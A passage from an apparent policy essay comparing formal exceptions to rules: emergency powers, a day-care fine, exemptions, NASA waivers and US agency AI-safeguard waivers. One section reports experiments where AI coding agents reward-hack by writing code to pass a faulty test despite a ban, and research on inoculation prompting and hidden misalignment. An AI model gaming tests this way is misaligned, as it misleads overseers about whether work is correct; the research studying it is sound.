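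The two positions are harder to separate in practice. Danish constitutional law recognises an unwritten doctrine of "constitutional necessity", which permits otherwise unconstitutional measures when the state faces a very serious threat. According to *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark*, court cases about the German occupation in the Second World War helped to establish the doctrine. Once courts approve an emergency measure with no basis in written law, later governments can cite the decision. Repeated approval may therefore create the standing exception that Gross wants to avoid.

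Comparing countries with and without constitutional emergency provisions doesn't settle the dispute, because the countries without them mostly use statutes and don't ask officials to break the law, as Gross's approach does. Under his approach, there would also be no formal uses to count, since every departure from the ordinary rules would be illegal.

An AI company could follow Gross by publishing a safety policy without exceptions and disclosing any violation immediately. This would work only if the company did so reliably and someone could impose a real penalty. A company that can excuse a violation by amending the policy the next day faces little of the uncertainty that Gross relies on.

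### The National Emergencies Act

The United States tried to restrain emergency powers through procedure. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933, and that they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. A president could use one declaration for almost any purpose. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson restricted American investment abroad under an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War.

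Since 1976, the National Emergencies Act has required presidents to declare each emergency publicly and name the laws that supply the powers they intend to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. The Act doesn't define an emergency, so the president still decides what counts as one.

By mid-2025, presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the Act, including those used to impose that year's emergency tariffs, and more than 40 were still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest of these in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis.

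If the National Emergencies Act was meant to make emergencies rare and short, it failed. But the rise from four open emergencies to more than 40 overstates the growth in the use of emergency powers. Most of the continuing emergencies support economic sanctions on particular countries or groups, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a president to declare an emergency before imposing such sanctions. Under the old system, a president could have taken many of the same measures under the Korean War emergency, without adding to the count.

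The one-year limit has been weak because the president decides whether to renew an emergency. For decades, Congress also ignored its duty to consider ending emergencies. Under the original Act, majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress cannot use such votes to override the executive, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. In 2023, it voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, and Joe Biden signed the resolution.

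Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 would eventually be enough to end an emergency. Like Ackerman's proposal, the Act has a time limit, a reporting duty and a role for the legislature, but an emergency under the Act continues unless a very large majority objects.

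## What do studies of people, organisations and AI agents show about permitted shortcuts?

Countries with different emergency powers also differ in many other ways, a problem that experiments can avoid. Few experiments have tested a formal exception, but some studies of people and AI systems come close. Records from schools and NASA cover longer periods and higher stakes.

### A small fine for late parents

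*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher stayed with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

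| | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at childcare centres that fined parents for them and fell slightly at centres that did not. Compared with the centres without a fine, the fine added about nine late pickups a week at a centre with about 34 children.

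These figures measure total departures from the rule. Staff already recorded who came late, and parents could not hide it, so neither better reporting nor a switch from secret to open breaches can explain the increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini propose that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract stated the opening hours but not what would happen if they were late. A parent who came late too often might have feared that the centre would exclude the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This would explain why lateness rose gradually, as parents tested the centres' reaction, and why it stayed high after the fine ended.

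Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe another explanation, in which the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy and weakened their sense of obligation to the teachers. If information matters most, an exception increases departures from the rule only among people who had feared a worse penalty than the one it sets. If obligation matters most, even people who already knew the penalty might break the rule more often.

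The fine was also low. A babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to what a babysitter would have charged for that time. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have deterred lateness.

When a French city fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city involved parents in designing the scheme, explained the fine as a response to the burden on staff, and based the amount on the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude children as a last resort, so parents still risked something worse than the fine. The scheme differed from Haifa's in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

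A company subject to an AI law can look up the maximum penalty, so it would learn less from a new exception than the parents learned from the fine. Voluntary safety frameworks are more like the day-care contract, because they often don't specify the consequences of a breach. A company that adds a mild consequence for departing from its framework may reassure staff who had imagined a worse one.

### Skips that people tried not to use

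The day-care centres never formally allowed lateness. Sharif and Shu (2021), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, tested something closer to a written exception. They asked students and staff at an American university to count their steps for five weeks. After a normal first week, each person received a daily goal 20% above their own average. They then randomly assigned 273 people to one of four weekly targets, and 28 of them dropped out or failed to keep records.

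| Weekly target | Days goal met | Days goal missed | Chance of meeting the goal the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.83 | 4.17 | 37% |
| Five days | 3.11 | 3.89 | 44% |
| Seven days, with two "emergency skips" a week | 4.00 | 3.00 | 55% |
| Seven days, with eight skips over four weeks | 3.82 | 3.18 | 48% |

Three of these groups had the same seven-day rule, and random assignment determined who also got an exception, so this is very close to an ideal test of permission. Missed days fell by 28% among people with weekly skips and by 24% among those who could use their skips at any time. Relaxing the rule to five days had a much smaller effect.

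People with weekly skips missed an average of three days a week. Even if they had used every skip, an average of at least one missed day a week would not have been covered. Missed days fell, but a count of skips would have understated them.

The skips worked partly because people tried to save them. *Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2016), an earlier write-up of the experiment, reports how often people met their goal on all seven days. Those with a five-day target did so in an average of 0.10 of the four weeks, compared with 0.40 for people with weekly skips and 0.49 for people with flexible ones. People paid no fine for using a skip, but they had to click a red button marked as an emergency.

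The other reason is that people who were allowed a skip could miss a day and still meet the week's target. A person with a strict seven-day target who misses Monday has already failed for the week, and may see little point in walking on Tuesday. Psychologists call this the "what-the-hell effect".

The walking data alone can't prove this. People did better the day after using a skip than the day after missing a day without one, but those who used a skip may have been more committed, and others may have run out of skips because they were struggling. Sharif and Shu therefore ran an online experiment with 1,206 people in which chance largely decided who failed. Participants played up to five word-search games, and the second game was nearly impossible for half of them. The researchers then counted how many of the remaining three games each person tried.

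Among people whose target was all five games, those who failed went on to try an average of 1.50 more games, and those who succeeded tried 2.03. Among people with the same target and one emergency point, the averages were 2.02 and 2.04. The exception almost completely removed the discouraging effect of failure.

An organisation could react in the same way. A company that misses one deadline under a rigid safety policy may stop treating the rest as binding. An exception for short delays could prevent this.

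But the walkers had volunteered for a fitness study and wanted to reach their goals. Nobody gained money or beat a rival by missing a day. The spreadsheet also showed the same blue bar for skipped and successful days, which may have helped people feel that they were still on track. These conditions might hold for a company's safety team, but probably not for a sales team with a competitor's product already on the market.

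The experiments also don't show how large an exception can be before it stops helping. Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that the best size of a reserve was a subject for further research. Flexible skips improved results only for people with enough self-control, while weekly skips helped people at every level of self-control. *Give me some Slack*, a student project that tried to repeat the finding with vegetarian meals, had only eight or nine people in some groups, which is too few to show much.

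### What happened when California closed an exemption

American states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school. Every state exempts children with a medical reason, and some also exempt children whose parents object. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) found that in 2015 the share of kindergarten pupils with a nonmedical exemption ranged from 0.4% to 6.2% across the states studied. Some of this variation may reflect how hard the exemptions are to get, but parents' attitudes also differ. California offers a cleaner comparison because it first made its exemption harder to get and then abolished it.

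In 2012, California passed a reform that required parents to receive counselling from a medical professional before claiming a personal-belief exemption from school vaccination requirements, according to *Convergence on Coercion*. It applied to pupils starting school from autumn 2014. The California Department of Public Health's *2019-2020 Kindergarten Immunization Assessment* shows that the share of kindergarten pupils with these exemptions fell by a quarter, from 3.2% in 2013–14 to 2.4% in 2015–16. The share with any exemption fell from 3.3% to about 2.5%, so there was no sign of parents switching to medical exemptions. However, a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in late 2014 may have changed some parents' minds about vaccination.

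California then abolished the exemption for pupils starting from autumn 2016. Some parents sought medical exemptions from doctors instead. To estimate how many, Nyathi and colleagues compared California with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier figures matched its own, and its counties with counties elsewhere. The table shows their estimates alongside a simple comparison of the state's totals. The last column divides the rise in other exemptions by the fall in nonmedical ones.

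| Comparison | Change in nonmedical exemptions (percentage points) | Change in other exemptions (percentage points) | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and similar states, to 2017 | −2.4 | +0.4 (medical) | 17% |
| Counties in California and elsewhere, to 2017 | −3.9 | +2.4 (medical) | 62% |
| State totals, 2015–16 to 2019–20 | −2.4 | +0.8 (medical) | 33% |
| State totals, 2015–16 to 2019–20 | −2.4 | +2.4 (all other exemptions) | 100% |

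The county estimate probably gives more weight to small counties with many objectors. Before the change, the average Californian county had a nonmedical exemption rate of 3.1%, compared with 2.4% statewide. Replacement also took time. CBS News' *More Than 95% Of Kindergartners Vaccinated In California* reported that permanent medical exemptions reached 0.7% in 2017–18, up 40% in one year, and by 2019–20 they were at 1.0%. A little of the last rise may be due to a change in recording, because in 2019 the state began counting a history of chickenpox as a medical exemption.

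The figure of 100% includes children whom the 2016 law placed outside the requirement, such as pupils at home-based private schools and in public "independent study" programmes without classroom teaching. By 2019–20, 1.6% of kindergarten pupils were in these groups and lacked vaccines, so the total share of exempt pupils was back at about its 2015–16 level.

Some of these pupils were not replacing an old exemption, because their families would have chosen independent study anyway. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no link between the law and a rise in homeschooling. Independent study was also a less serious departure than the old exemption, because an unvaccinated child who studies at home does not expose a classroom to measles.

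In 2021, California tightened the remaining route, medical exemptions, by requiring doctors to issue new ones through a state database and follow national criteria. State staff can review exemptions from any doctor who submits five or more in a year, according to CSBA, the state's school boards association. The California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025* shows that medical exemptions fell to 0.1%, but the share of pupils who lacked vaccines and were outside the requirement rose to 3.1%. The two shares total 3.2%, almost exactly the share of exempt pupils in 2013–14.

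Parents did not necessarily move from one route to the other. Independent study expanded during the pandemic, and the department doesn't know how many pupils are in independent study in total. But in El Dorado County, 38% of kindergarten pupils attend virtual schools, and only 40% of those pupils have all their vaccines, compared with 96% in the county's classrooms.

In New York, by contrast, medical exemptions stayed at about 0.2% in public schools and 0.3% in other schools after the state ended nonmedical exemptions in 2019, according to *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake*. So closing one exemption doesn't always lead people to use the nearest alternative.

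California's exemptions were also never the main reason that pupils lacked vaccines. The share of pupils without all required vaccines fell by 5.4 percentage points, from 9.8% in 2013–14 to 4.4% in 2016–17, while exemptions fell by only 1.8 points. A larger group had entered as "conditional" admissions, which are meant for children who still need doses but are not yet overdue. Schools had been applying this category too loosely, and after health departments helped them apply it properly, it shrank from 6.9% in 2014–15 to 1.7% in 2019–20.

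Use of an exemption can rise for reasons other than the procedure for getting one. CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* reports that 4.2% of kindergarten pupils nationally had exemptions in 2025–26, up from 3.6% a year earlier, with increases in 41 states. The paediatrician James Campbell blamed confusion over federal vaccine advice.

The doctors are the most useful part of this comparison for an AI regulator, because they resemble private auditors who certify that a developer qualifies for an exception and who may want to please the client. A regulator could supervise such auditors as California does when it reviews doctors who often sign exemptions. Parents are less like developers, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and each decides about one child. A regulator of five or six leading AI companies could examine every claim, but would find it harder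 to refuse a powerful applicant.

### The Space Shuttle's accumulated waivers

Engineers set detailed requirements for every part of the Space Shuttle. When a part failed to meet one, NASA could fix it or grant a waiver, which excused it from the requirement in that case. For a waiver, engineers had to analyse the danger and document why the shuttle could still fly safely. Managers then decided whether to accept the risk.

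The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports that the shuttle programme had nearly 6,000 waivers at the time. Of these, 1,672 covered accepted flaws in critical systems, where a failure could destroy the shuttle. That was twice as many as when Challenger exploded in 1986.

NASA's waivers were supposed to record particular decisions, but many became permanent. NASA had purged its list of waivers after the Challenger accident, and most of those in force in 2003 dated from then. Managers did not have to renew them, so an old decision could stand through dozens of flights.

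Review was also weak. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support". An earlier team that investigated an engine malfunction during a 1999 launch had warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers. Everyone had access to the paperwork, but there was too much for anyone to understand the combined danger.

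The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a related process in a study of the Challenger accident. Engineers and managers knew of a flaw, saw shuttles fly safely despite it, and gradually came to treat it as acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It differs from ordinary rule-breaking because they mostly followed NASA's procedures. Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) lists the idea among the subjects the Board studied in both accidents.

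This history shows how a formal exception can make departures routine, but not that the waivers caused more of them, because nobody can observe a shuttle programme without waivers. Without them, managers might have repaired more parts, grounded the fleet, or flown with the same flaws and less documentation. A member of the Board told TIME that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some.

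The totals are also a poor measure of danger. A review after the accident cut nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500 without NASA repairing 5,500 defects. Most of the fall seems to have come from correcting the records. Thousands of the old waivers covered parts that no longer flew, equipment that engineers had since redesigned, or obsolete procedures. One type of problem could also produce hundreds of separate waivers.

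Of the human examples, NASA most resembles an AI developer. The same programme had to launch on time and decide which safety requirements to waive. Catastrophic failures were rare, so even many successful flights were little evidence that a waiver was safe. The Board recommended giving an independent group the sole authority to grant waivers. Waivers in US federal AI policy raise similar questions about expiry and independence.

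### AI agents that see a cheat accepted

Researchers can have AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, repeat the same decision thousands of times. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

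Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. If an agent couldn't complete the task, it was supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass.

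When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Because one group worked alone and the other in teams, this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the sentence.

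The agents learned from the sentence what would actually happen if they broke the rule, as parents did from the day-care fine. The sentence did not permit cheating, and the instructions still banned it.

A teammate's cheat had a larger effect. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
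|---|---|
| No teammate's work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |

Vaid considers whether agents cheated because the "accepted" label worked as permission or because the teammate's code showed them how. The table suggests that both happened, though on a rough comparison the example itself had the larger effect. Adding an unlabelled example raised cheating by 57 percentage points, and labelling it "accepted" raised cheating by a further 32.

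Permission may therefore seem to have a larger effect in other settings than it does, partly because people are also learning from each other. When one AI company publicly uses an exception, its rivals learn that departing from the rule is tolerated and how to justify doing so. A regulator that publishes each rejected claim in full could spread the arguments it meant to discourage.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When an honest agent used the team chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it.

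The effect on later behaviour was more limited. Some agents saw an accepted cheat on one problem, then moved to a new problem in the same conversation with no teammate's work in view. Of these, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. After cheating had spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

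The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that other researchers found that an earlier one copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These experiments directly resemble one part of an AI company's work, because developers already use teams of agents to write software. They are a weaker guide to how the company itself would behave, because the agents faced no fines or public criticism and could not pass the test honestly. A company can usually comply, even if doing so is slow or expensive.

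### Asking for a shortcut during training

Permission can have a different effect when an AI system is still learning. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also misbehave in other situations. Developers can try to prevent the cheating with better tests, but those are expensive and never perfect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), some of them at Anthropic, trained a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming answers that worked only for the test case shown. In some training runs, each problem included an instruction to write this kind of code. They then tested every model on new problems without the instruction.

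Models trained with an instruction to cheat wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained on the same answers without it. Two of the four instructions produced a model that did better than the original, even though every training example contained a cheat. The researchers hypothesise that a model can treat requested cheating as obedience, so it doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, which suggests that the content of the request mattered.

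In separate experiments, the same method reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It was sometimes sensitive to wording. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" they were.

This study measures only how the instruction affects other behaviour. The researchers supplied the training answers, which contained the same amount of cheating with and without the instruction. If a model generated its own answers and received rewards for passing tests, an instruction to cheat could make it cheat more during training, even if it cheated less afterwards. Wichers and colleagues left that kind of training for later work.

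The benefit may also depend on how developers test for it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common training fixes can hide bad behaviour, so that a model seems safe under ordinary prompts but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

Companies are only a loose comparison because a written exception permits a departure from a rule but doesn't request one. The closest match is a company that tells its staff exactly when and why it is relaxing a safeguard. Staff who know that a departure is exceptional may be less likely to conclude that safeguards in general don't matter. The walkers in Sharif and Shu's study behaved somewhat like this, returning to their goal more readily after skipping it, but no one has run the equivalent experiment inside a company.

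## How often have US agencies waived their own AI safeguards?

Officials in US civilian agencies can waive some of their own safety requirements for AI, much as NASA's shuttle managers could waive theirs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, has allowed this since March 2024. Two years later, reporters found hardly any waivers in the public record, although the rule no longer covered many AI systems for other reasons.

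### The rule and its deadline

The Biden administration issued the first version of the rule, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), as memorandum M-24-10. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI or stop using the systems. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI.

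AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It can be high-impact even when a human makes the final decision. M-25-21 also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, decisions about benefits and job applicant screening.

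Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: test the system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer reviews and appeals to the people it affects, and accept feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and whoever accepts the risk must sign the assessment.

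Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply, so an agency that switches off a noncompliant system has followed the rule.

### How an agency grants a waiver

A waiver excuses a particular AI system from one or more of the seven practices. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant one, after consulting other officials and obtaining a risk assessment of that system in its setting. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, an agency might waive some testing of a flood-warning system if the delay from testing would leave people without warnings for a whole season.

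The officer can revoke a waiver at any time, and must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The officer also keeps a central record of waivers, reconsiders a waiver if the system or its use changes significantly, and certifies each year that it is still valid.

An agency must publish a summary of each waiver or state publicly that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for publishing the summaries. An agency that withholds an AI system from its public list must still publish how many such systems have waivers, and how many practices it has waived for each.

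Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 feared that chief AI officers would have too much discretion over waivers, according to OMB's response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Commenters proposed limiting how long waivers could last, disclosing them publicly or abolishing them. OMB added the annual certification and the public summaries, but no time limit.

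The annual certification should make it harder for old waivers to stay in place as NASA's did. But the decision is not independent, because the chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI use in the agency, and OMB does not have to approve the waiver.

### What changed between the two memoranda

The finding a chief AI officer must make to waive a safeguard is word for word the same in M-25-21 as in the Biden administration's memorandum. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) nevertheless describes the M-25-21 waiver standard as broader and more permissive. M-25-21 made larger changes to the other ways of avoiding the safeguards.

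| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needed for a waiver | The practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same |
| Who can decide that a presumed use is not covered | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When OMB must receive that decision | Within 30 days | On request |
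| Extra time for one system | Up to a year, if OMB agrees | None |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

The definition of covered AI may also have narrowed, but by less than some accounts suggest, because agencies already had to apply a "principal basis" test under the Biden administration's memo M-24-10. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) presents that test as the Trump administration's, in contrast to the Biden administration's concern with AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

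Agencies used the extensions heavily while they were available. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), agencies had identified 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses by 16 December 2024, and 206 of them (91%) had received an extension. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks.

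An extension required more outside scrutiny than a waiver. The agency had to send OMB a detailed justification, describe how it would limit the risks in the meantime and explain how it would eventually comply. But it only had to show that it could not feasibly meet the deadline. To justify a waiver, it had to argue that the safeguard itself was harmful or obstructed critical work, an argument that fits poorly when the agency simply hasn't finished an impact assessment.

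The extensions illustrate how much the trigger matters. Agencies sought outside approval for about nine in ten of the covered systems when the exception fitted their problem, a lack of time. This does not prove that the extensions increased total departures. Without them, agencies might have finished sooner or switched systems off, but they might also have kept running the systems in breach of the rule.

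M-25-21 set a new deadline for all agencies, four months after the longest extensions would have expired. It did not renew the extensions, but an agency that had relied on one could benefit from the later deadline without requesting more time.

### One waiver in the public record

In autumn 2025, agencies published plans for complying with M-25-21. The federal technology news site FedScoop examined about 20 of them in *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). It reported that most agencies had set up a waiver process, but none said it had approved a waiver. Four, including the Department of Labor and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said they had found no use that needed one.

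Some agencies made waivers harder to get than OMB required. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025). Langevin found that requests at the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, must go to both a board of senior officials and the chief AI officer.

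After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that most did not mention waivers in their lists of AI systems, and a few listed waivers as an option without using them. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. Its chief AI officer had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had labelled this tool "not high-impact", so it apparently did not need a waiver.

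These lists, called inventories, provide a rough denominator for a waiver rate. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. One waiver among 445 uses would be a rate of about 0.2%, but the Los Alamos tool is not one of the 445. The denominator is also too large, because it includes systems that agencies have not deployed. The VA, for instance, reported 215 high-impact uses but had deployed only about 90 of them.

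The inventories are a poor source for a better count of waivers. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally based on OMB's data, sorts the answers about each safeguard into "established", "in progress", "not applicable" and "not stated", with no category for waivers. It lists independent review as established for 37 high-impact uses, in progress for 90 and not stated for 318. Many of the missing answers are legitimate, because only deployed high-impact systems have to answer. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Agencies had compiled much of the inventory data before the April deadline, so these gaps were not necessarily breaches.

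### How systems left the rule without a waiver

Agencies changed many entries in their inventories around the deadline. The table lists cases from two FedScoop articles, the April one and *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers an update the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted in July.

| What happened | Agency | System |
|---|---|---|
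| Relabelled as not high-impact | Energy | Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Relabelled as not high-impact | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Records management system |
| Relabelled as not high-impact | DHS | Mobile identity tool for travellers; database of visa applicants |
| Moved to an earlier stage or retired | VA | Four high-impact systems |
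| Moved back to a pilot | DHS | Licence-plate tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) |
| Retired | State | One high-impact system |
| Retired | DHS | ICE's "Hurricane Score" and résumé screening tool; Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water |
| Still incomplete after the deadline | NASA | Its only high-impact system, which lacked an independent review and finished monitoring plans |
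| Still incomplete after the deadline | State | Two systems with no information about appeals |
| Still incomplete after the deadline | EPA | Its only deployed high-impact system |

Not all of these depart from the rule. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. If the tool did not comply with M-25-21, retiring it was one of the two options the memo allowed. A researcher at Brookings guessed that the tool had not worked as intended.

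Some of the relabelling also looks reasonable. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and few of its outputs are likely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. DHS said that the visa database works as an advanced search function and does not itself determine decisions, though officers also use its facial recognition to detect fraud.

Other changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for relabelling its identity tool, and it deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE's licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025 when the agency moved it back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, and ICE did not explain the change.

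Agencies had begun relabelling AI uses before the deadline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a strict label and 32 lost it. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses included AI that helps FBI field offices sort threats. Eight uses gained the stricter label.

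The 2025 inventory also lists 110 uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact but decided were not, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, calls the "principal basis" wording a possible loophole. AI often informs a human decision, and it can be hard to tell whether it was a principal basis for that decision or only one consideration.

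The Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its 447 AI uses high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* notes that the few uses the department had flagged a year earlier had all lost the stricter label. One of those uses analysed data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop could not tell whether the department had misclassified anything.

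An agency can also reclassify a whole category of AI systems at once. Under M-25-21, AI used to screen job applicants is presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). If agencies follow this advice, they could use many of these systems without the safeguards and without issuing waivers.

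### Was a waiver simply the most burdensome way out?

Waiving practices for a system takes more work than relabelling the system as not high-impact, and it exempts the agency from fewer requirements. Suppose a system lacks four of the seven practices. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must justify omitting all four, report to OMB and certify the waiver every year, and the agency must still follow the other three. If an official instead decides that the system is not high-impact, the agency needs only one written explanation and doesn't have to follow any of the seven. The same pattern appeared in trade, where safeguards were the official exception but antidumping duties were easier to use.

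Agencies may have found it easier to do nothing than to waive the safeguards. In 2023, commenters asked OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to such penalties in advance. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop non-compliant uses but sets no penalty if they don't. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact system had the proper guardrails, even though its own inventory showed that two were unfinished.

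Real compliance explains part of the low number of waivers. The VA filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, so neither would need a waiver. But these are the agencies' own descriptions, and a completed entry does not show how good the testing or review was.

Late reporting explains another part. When FedScoop looked in April, the Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce and Transportation departments had not posted updated inventories. The first three had 171 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. They could have granted waivers that nobody outside government had seen. FedScoop's account of Homeland Security's July update mentions relabelling, retirements and a return to pilot status, but no waivers.

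Some agencies may also lack the staff to comply. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made human oversight of AI unsustainable. A lack of staff is not in itself a ground for a waiver. An honest official in that position could switch the system off, but could not easily justify a waiver by claiming that human oversight would make the system more dangerous.

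The narrow grounds for a waiver probably explain its rare use better than the paperwork does, since agencies did plenty of paperwork for extensions in 2024. The ease of relabelling matters too, but its effect depends on how many of the new labels are wrong, which nobody has measured. If one in ten of the 110 presumed uses was wrongly excluded, 11 systems would have gone without the safeguards that way, compared with the single waiver described in the public record.

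An independent check of those labels would be more informative than a longer list of waivers. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory, and its inspector general has since called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). If OMB made relabelling harder, some agencies would probably apply for waivers instead, so the number of waivers would rise even if more systems had safeguards than before.

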